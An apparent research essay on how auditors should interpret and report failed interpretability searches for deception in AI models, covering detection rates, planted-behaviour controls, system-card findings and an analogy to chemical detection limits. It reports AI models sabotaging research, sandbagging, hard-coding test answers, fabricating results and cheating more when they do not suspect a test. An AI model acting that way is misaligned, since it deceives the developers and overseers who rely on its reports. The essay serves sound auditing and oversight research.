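An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and most included one other tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The last column below shows what a starting probability of 30% would become after a failed search if the detection rate equaled the success rate and the false alarm rate were 5%.

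| Tool | Success rate | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 23% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | 26% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% | 24% |
| Putting words in the model's mouth, with a helper model | 51.6% | 18% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% | 17% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% | 16% |

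The last column overstates what a real auditor could achieve, because an auditor with ten guesses would not know which one to believe. The false-alarm rate is an assumption. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to guess, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the four types of model. The agent received a filtered list of the latents most active on 50 general prompts, taken from a public dictionary made for the original Llama model. The dictionary helped most when the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. Even in this case, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer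 questions about activations) did better, at 14 of 16.

Some of the failures were the agent's fault. For the model that hard-coded its answers, the dictionary produced a latent about the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with other tools, and conclude that a tool can find the right evidence without helping the investigator.

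For the same reason, a test on known examples can overstate the detection rate of a blind search. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* reports that a replicable set of latents distinguishes between responses in which a model from Anthropic's auditing game conceals its objective and responses in which it confesses. This is evidence that the dictionary carries information about concealment, but the comparison starts from responses already sorted into the two groups, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

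### How many controls are enough?

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a real audit. They trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, using the same settings as Anthropic's actual audits, and a researcher who normally takes part in those audits had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. It had found incriminating transcripts for the other two, but they were lost among thousands of others.

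Three out of three sounds like a detection rate of 100%, but it is a very small sample. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent controls is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 3, m is about 63%. An audit with that miss rate would still catch all three saboteurs about one time in twenty.

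For larger n there is a convenient shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − m is about −m when m is small, so

m ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, an auditor who finds the target in all 30 controls can't rule out a miss rate of about 10%. In the earlier example, a miss rate of 10% would lower the probability from 30% to about 4%, compared with 2% for a miss rate of 5%. An auditor needs about 60 controls without a miss to support a miss rate below 5%, and about 300 to support one below 1%.

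The rule applies only when there are no misses, but the same reasoning extends to searches with misses. For example, finding 7 of 10 planted behaviours is compatible with a detection rate as low as about 39%.

The controls also have to be independent. If a dictionary can't represent a behaviour, running the agent 16 times on the same model will produce 16 related failures, which count as roughly one. The 56 models in *AuditBench* share 14 behaviours, so a tool that found the behaviour in all 56 might have passed only 14 independent tests. In that case, its miss rate could still be as high as 19%.

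### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The rule of three also assumes that the controls are a fair sample of the cases the auditor is worried about, but the controls may be easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and easily interpreted part of its representations. A behaviour that emerges gradually throughout training may be more diffuse and harder to find. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' test had not been trained to hide what they did, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A model under pressure to hide a behaviour may lower the detection rate of whatever method the auditor uses.

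How much a failed search lowers the probability also depends on the behaviour being sought. One reader of Anthropic's post on auditing agents noted that the agents had missed sandbagging on research and hard-coding of test cases, which the reader considered among the most dangerous of the planted behaviours. An average over all ten would overstate how well the agents find the most dangerous ones.

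Planted cases can also be too hard if the training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small public models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had made the models worse at conversation and left their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the base model's. The researchers retrained all 80 with a gentler method and ran the same interpretability tools again. One of these tools, the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another collection of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

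So a tool can fail on a control because the control is a broken model, and the measured detection rate will then be too low. The opposite error occurred in the same collection. Training on made-up documents left traces in the activations that pointed directly to the planted behaviour, which would make some tools look better than they are. Wang and colleagues suggest checking controls for both problems, and moving a trained model's weights part of the way back towards the base model:

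new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × trained weights

A smaller q makes the model more natural and the behaviour weaker. This improves the controls, but it can't show that natural deception looks like the planted kind.

The disagreement that Strevens described therefore recurs over the detection rate. Two auditors can agree that a search found 27 of 30 planted behaviours and still disagree about what share of natural ones it would find. Controls still narrow the dispute, because an auditor who believes the rate for natural behaviours is much lower has to explain how they differ from the planted ones.

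### Can anyone prove a negative?

In a May 2025 essay on deceptive AI, Neel Nanda argues that interpretability can find evidence of deception, but that rigorously proving its absence seems incredibly hard. He concludes that failing to find misalignment is only weak evidence that there is none. Researchers might have missed it, and they do not know if they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure. Their tools are error-prone, and they have no ground truth to check explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part, but he is not certain.

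With a detection rate of 60%, "little" seems slightly too strong, since a clean result halves the probability. But his main claim is about high reliability, for which he tentatively suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If we start from a 30% probability that a model has the target, and false alarms occur 5% of the time, a single search would need a detection rate of about 99.8% to give us 99.9% confidence that the target is absent. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take around 1,350 independent controls without a miss, all similar to the real target. *AuditBench* has 56, and its best tool fails on them 42% of the time.

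Nanda does not think behavioural tests can reach this standard for superintelligent systems either. He recommends combining many imperfect methods, and argues that even an inaccurate one is worth adding if its errors are not correlated with the others' errors. He also hedges his forecast because he finds it hard to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

One reader replied that researchers may not need to prove that a model has no deceptive mechanism. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, which might contain one. Another reader agreed in principle, but said that no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

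A further reply was that even the part of an activation that a dictionary rebuilds may not be fully "understood". The exact strengths of the latents may carry information that nobody has noticed, and some latents may not mean quite what their labels suggest. Running the model on the rebuilt activations would remove neither problem. The experiment on harmful intent supports this worry, because for familiar kinds of request, leaving out the part that the dictionary failed to rebuild would have removed almost none of the information about intent.

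## How an audit should word a negative finding

An auditor has to report a failed search, and many people will read only one sentence about it. "The model has no deception feature" is a poor choice for that sentence because readers can take it to mean any of the five claims in the earlier table, and it leaves out everything they need to judge the search. We can add the missing details one at a time until the evidence supports the sentence.

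### Rebuilding the sentence

The auditor should first state what the finding denies. "Deception" is usually broader than what anyone searched for, and "feature" could mean a latent or something in the model. If the auditor was worried about a model telling users it has finished work when it has not, and looked for latents, the finding could read "No latent in our dictionaries distinguishes false reports of finished work from true ones." This wording limits the claim to the dictionaries, so nobody should mistake it for a promise about behaviour. The finding also needs a criterion for "distinguishes", such as the earlier one of firing on at least 80% of the false reports and at most 1% of the true ones. A small group of latents may also meet that criterion.

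The auditor should then list the dictionary widths, the number of live latents, the sparsity, the layers and the training text. The auditor should also name the model version, since laboratories often study an earlier version than the one they release.

The search procedure matters as much as the settings. With the same dictionary, an auditor who reads labels can get the opposite result from one who ranks every latent by how differently it fires on two sets of transcripts. In the insider-trading experiment, the ranking turned up latents that a search for "deception" would have missed.

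Readers can use the detection rate to judge how surprising the failure is. For a search of dictionaries, good controls are concepts that a linear probe can detect in the same activations. The auditor should name the controls, because a search that finds latents for 30 languages has an excellent detection rate that has little relevance to false reports.

Finally, the auditor should give the result of a second method and say which conclusions the finding doesn't support. The finished statement might read as follows, with invented numbers throughout:

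> In 12 dictionaries trained on the released version of the model, we found no latent or group of up to five latents that fired on at least 80% of 300 false reports of finished work and at most 1% of 300 true ones. We trained the dictionaries on equal amounts of web text and chat, with widths of 65,000, 1 million and 4 million (the widest had 2.9 million live latents), at two sparsity levels and two layers. In each one, we ranked the live latents by how differently they fired on 600 other reports and tested the top 200, using a criterion we had fixed in advance. The same search succeeded for 21 of 30 control concepts that linear probes can read from these layers, including refusal, flattery and requests for malware. It also found a match in 1 of 30 trials in which we randomly labelled true reports "false". A linear probe separated false reports from true ones with an AUROC of 0.91, so the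 activations contain information that our search did not find in the dictionaries. We did not test whether the model uses this information or how often it makes false reports, and we did not look for other kinds of deception, such as misleading omissions.

This sentence should not reassure readers who were reassured by the original. The search missed nearly a third of its controls, and with only 30 of them, the true detection rate could be as low as about 53%. The probe also shows that the information was there. If the search had found all 30 controls and the probe had scored 0.52, a finding in the same format would have been much stronger.

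The statement is too long for an executive summary. A fair short version would be: "We found no latent for false reports of finished work in 12 dictionaries, although a probe could detect them." The second half is necessary because without it readers could infer the opposite of what the audit found.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's account of its failed search for grader awareness in Mythos 5 already includes several of these pieces. Anthropic attributes the failure to the dictionaries or the search procedure, and reports the results of two other methods. It had not tested whether the awareness makes a model more misaligned, but it named an experiment that would help to settle this, which is to strengthen the awareness artificially and look for more exploitative behaviour.

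The account doesn't give the widths of the dictionaries, the number of latents examined, or any control concept that the same procedure found, so a reader can't tell whether the search failed in one small dictionary or in twenty large ones.

Other system cards from 2026 report different pieces. The table covers only findings from inside the models.

| Model | Negative finding | Settings and search | Detection rate | Second method |
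|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | No concerning latents fired as the model wrote a query | One transcript, one layer | None, but the latents fired later | None at that moment |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Dictionaries could not measure grader awareness | Not described | None | Natural language autoencoder and probes |
| Opus 5 (July) | Treating notes to later sessions as self-preservation is not concerning in itself | Flagged transcripts, early version | None | None |
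| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No pattern found indicates a significant misalignment concern | Flagged transcripts, early version | None | None |

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an AI investigator use a natural language autoencoder to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. It found ten kinds of behaviour, including knowingly making things up and leaving out a caveat that the model considered important. In one transcript, the model wrote that a new game strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running anything. The descriptions of its activations called the passage fabricated. Anthropic judged that none of the ten indicated a significant concern. This is easy to misread, because it is a judgement about how serious the findings are, not about whether the model represents its own fabrications. Readers could assess it more easily if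 Anthropic had said what would count as a significant concern.

The choice of transcripts also limits the finding. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the investigator examined transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged. It could explain suspicious behaviour, but it had little chance of finding a model that thought about deceiving people while appearing to behave well. Transcript coverage was better for Mythos 5, because Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty and other concerns on every transcript during most of the later stages of training.

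Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the model's system card uses a score from 1 to 10 for how far the model internally treats a situation as a test and acts on it. A score of 1 means that this state is "absent from the readouts", a careful wording that limits the denial to what the tools displayed. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the state is present but doesn't affect what the model does. Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher.

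The other 57% therefore combine transcripts where the tools detected nothing with transcripts where they detected awareness that seemed to have no effect. Anthropic had kept such cases apart in its results for Mythos Preview. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, it detected no awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns and classed another 9.4% as ambiguous. A separate ambiguous category is an easy improvement that stops unclear results from counting as absences. Cheema's main complaint, though, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

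### How chemists report "not detected"

Analytical chemists have had to word negative findings for much longer than AI auditors. A laboratory that tests water for a radioactive substance can't show that the water contains none, because every detector also registers some background radiation. Chemists long reported detection limits without agreeing on what the term meant. In 1968, Lloyd Currie of the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) applied eight common definitions to the same simple measurement. According to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, the resulting limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

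Currie distinguished two quantities that chemists had confused. The critical level is the reading above which a chemist reports a detection. The detection limit is the smallest true amount that the procedure can be expected to detect. To calculate them, the chemist chooses acceptable risks of a false detection and of a missed one, usually 5% each.

We can work through the measurement that Currie used. A detector registers 10% of the decays in a sample, as well as 20 background counts per minute. In ten minutes, it registers about 200 background counts, which vary by about √200 ≈ 14 from one measurement to the next. The chemist measures the sample, measures a blank for the same time and subtracts. For this procedure, Currie's formulas give

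critical level = 2.33 × 14.1 ≈ 33 counts

detection limit = 4.65 × 14.1 ≈ 66 counts

The factor 2.33 is 1.645 × √2. In a normal distribution, only 5% of readings are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and the √2 accounts for variation in the blank as well as the sample. The detection limit is twice the critical level because a sample with a true strength of exactly 33 counts will read below the critical level half the time, and the chemist will miss it. At 66 counts, the chemist will miss it only 5% of the time.

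At 10% efficiency over ten minutes, 66 counts correspond to 66 decays per minute. So if the difference is 20 counts, the laboratory reports "not detected" with a detection limit of 66 decays per minute. That limit is low enough for a regulator who worries about 500 decays per minute, but not for one who worries about 10.

### What carries over to features

The distinction between the two quantities also applies to audits. When Anthropic screened transcripts of Mythos Preview and flagged only those where a latent reached the 99th percentile, it set something like a critical level. This threshold controls false alarms, but an auditor who reports only the threshold leaves out the more important quantity, which is how much deception the screen would miss.

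Currie's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data* treats detection limits as properties of a specific measurement process. An auditor's detection rate is likewise specific to one search procedure and a particular set of dictionaries, so the auditor has to measure it again after changing either. To estimate false alarms, auditors also need models or sets of transcripts that lack the target, just as chemists need blanks, but *AuditBench* had none.

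The unit does not carry over. A chemist can say that one sample contains twice as much caesium as another, but nobody has agreed on what it would mean for a model to have twice as much of a deception feature. The candidates measure different things:

- How often the concept appears in the dictionary's training text. The frequency threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet resembles a detection limit in this unit, although it marks an even chance of finding a latent, where a chemist would want 95%. It also measures an amount in the text, and a model could rely heavily on a concept that the text rarely mentions.
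- How strongly the concept is present in the activations. This depends on the layer and on how the researcher scales the activations.
- How much the model's behaviour changes when researchers remove the concept. This is closest to what an auditor cares about, but researchers can't measure it for a concept they haven't found.

For silence claims, there is a natural unit: the share of transcripts in which the model deceives someone. Call this share r. Suppose that a latent fires on a fraction s of deceptive transcripts and never on honest ones, and that the auditor examines n transcripts chosen at random. The chance that the latent fires at least once is

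1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ

By the rule of three, the chance that at least one deception latent fires reaches 95% when the deception rate r is about 3 / (ns), where n is the number of transcripts and s is the sensitivity. With 10,000 transcripts and a sensitivity of 50%, the limit is 0.06%. The auditor could then write: "No deception latent fired in 10,000 transcripts. If the model had deceived someone in at least 0.06% of them, there would have been at least a 95% chance of one firing." If the sensitivity were only 10%, the limit would be 0.3%. An auditor who hasn't measured the sensitivity can't calculate a limit.

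Collecting more data also lowers the detection limit less reliably in an audit than in chemistry. A chemist can halve the limit by counting for four times as long, because random variation in the background averages out. Running more transcripts through a dictionary lowers the limit only for the kinds of deception on which its latents can fire.

Decades after Currie's paper, the EPA (2015) wrote that using hypothesis tests for detection still caused confusion and disagreement among radiochemists and project managers. Auditors should expect at least as much trouble detecting features, which have no settled unit because they depend on dictionary size.

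### Hedges that carry information

A caveat is useful if it would change with the quality of the audit, as "Our search missed 9 of 30 controls" would. "Our methods are imperfect, and we cannot rule out deception" is true whether the auditor searched 600 dictionaries or glanced at a few labels, so it doesn't help a reader tell a thorough audit from a careless one.

The UK AI Security Institute's results from testing Opus 5, which Anthropic reprinted in its system card, include several useful hedges. In one test, the model took over partway through a task in which an AI had already begun to compromise safety research. It actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. The institute added that it had covered only a limited range of scenarios, that it had tested only for research sabotage, and that the model could tell the tests from real use when asked.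 Each of these limits rules out a specific inference, and the last also suggests which way the result is likely to be wrong.

Reporting the sample size helps even when an audit leaves out other details. Anthropic looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 500 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A grading model scored none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Anthropic didn't report how much sandbagging the grader would catch, but readers can try their own assumptions. The upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6% of transcripts, if the grader catches all of it, and 1.2% if it catches half.

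A good recent example of a negative finding with a stated scope comes from outside interpretability. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

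That last phrase works somewhat like a detection limit, with severity in place of an amount. Finding the four incidents again served as a small positive control. A search that misses 53% of incidents would still find all four one time in twenty if they were independent, and they were not very independent, because all four happened in tests from the same outside partner. The report is still much more useful than a bare "we found no other incidents", because it lets readers make this criticism.

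For each way a negative finding could be wrong, the auditor should give a number or describe a test that someone could run to get one. After that, the auditor can stop hedging on that point. Some doubts, such as whether natural deception resembles the controls, will never have a good number. The auditor should mention these once, with the likely direction of the error.

General warnings about a tool belong where the audit introduces the tool. For example, Anthropic cautions that a description from a natural language autoencoder shows, by itself, only that the model associates its situation with a concept. Repeating this warning after every finding would make it harder to see which findings are especially doubtful.

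Auditors can also hedge too much. If no latent in a dictionary met the criterion, the auditor should write exactly that. Writing "The dictionary may not appear to contain a clear deception latent" adds doubt about the one thing the search established, and readers have to guess what is actually uncertain.

### Are hedged findings useless for release decisions?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model and can't get a yes or no from a page about 12 dictionaries. Someone who asked whether the model will deceive customers could fairly complain that the auditor answered a different question. They could also ask why anyone should pay for the finding if it has so many conditions that it fits any decision.

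According to NIST, chemists' customers also want a binary answer, such as safe or unsafe. To provide one, the regulator decides what amount matters, and the laboratory shows that its detection limit is lower. Comparing the two numbers gives a binary answer without requiring the laboratory to claim more certainty than it has. For an audit, a regulator could similarly require a detection rate of at least 90% on a specified set of controls and agreement from a second method. A hedged finding could then be judged by whether it meets that requirement.

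A finding can also count as one layer of evidence among several, as in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report bases its claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce misalignment, the specific training of the models in question and the alignment assessment. Other claims concern whether safeguards would limit the harm if the model were misaligned. A dictionary search would be a small part of one of these layers, so it would not need to settle the matter alone.

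This reply works only if the layers fail for different reasons. Behavioural tests fail when a model recognizes them, and recent models often do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with more safeguards) cheated in 34% of runs in one environment designed to tempt a model into cheating. When the prompt mentioned that the environment was a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, but it shows how a behavioural test could make a model look better than it is.

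A search inside the model has other weaknesses, such as narrow dictionaries and misleading labels, but these would not obviously get worse if the model suspected it was being tested. The search could therefore reveal something that behavioural tests miss. Much of this advantage disappears if the auditor examines only transcripts that behavioural monitors have flagged, as with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, because the search would then miss any deception that the monitors missed.

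Tools that look inside a model can also help correct the behavioural evidence. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes that model's system card, in which Anthropic reports that suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. An auditor can use such a result to adjust the behavioural findings, which is probably more valuable than reporting that another latent is missing.

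The objection holds when no result of the search would have delayed the release, because a negative result then can't support the release either. Developers should therefore write down, before they search, what they would do if they found a deception feature. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's decisions about biological risk are usually good, but that it should state what test score would have crossed its threshold.

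### Which decisions can rest on a few widths?

A negative finding limited to certain dictionary widths proves almost nothing about the model, but it can be enough to make decisions about those dictionaries. In the earlier example, the company that planned to use one as a monitor could train another dictionary on more chat data or use a probe instead.

A negative finding can also contribute to decisions that are limited and easy to reverse. Before letting its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review to guard against damage to its internal systems. A negative finding from a few dictionaries could reasonably form part of such a review if monitoring continued afterwards and the company could withdraw the model. The finding deserves less weight if the model could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed.

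A developer should not rely on the finding to remove a safeguard. If a company stops monitoring a model for deception because its dictionaries have no deception latent, it loses a check that might have caught what the dictionaries missed. A developer also should not rely on the finding to let a model work unsupervised where one successful deception could be catastrophic. That decision requires a low rate of deception on unfamiliar tasks, and the absence of a latent at three dictionary widths provides no estimate of that rate.

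A developer that reports finding a deception latent in last year's model and none in this year's could mislead readers into concluding that the new model is more honest. The new model needs its own dictionary, and a difference in width, training text or the share of dead latents could produce the same result. The developer would have to match these settings and show that the search finds the same controls in both models. Even then, it would need behavioural evidence to claim that honesty had improved, because the comparison covers only the latents.
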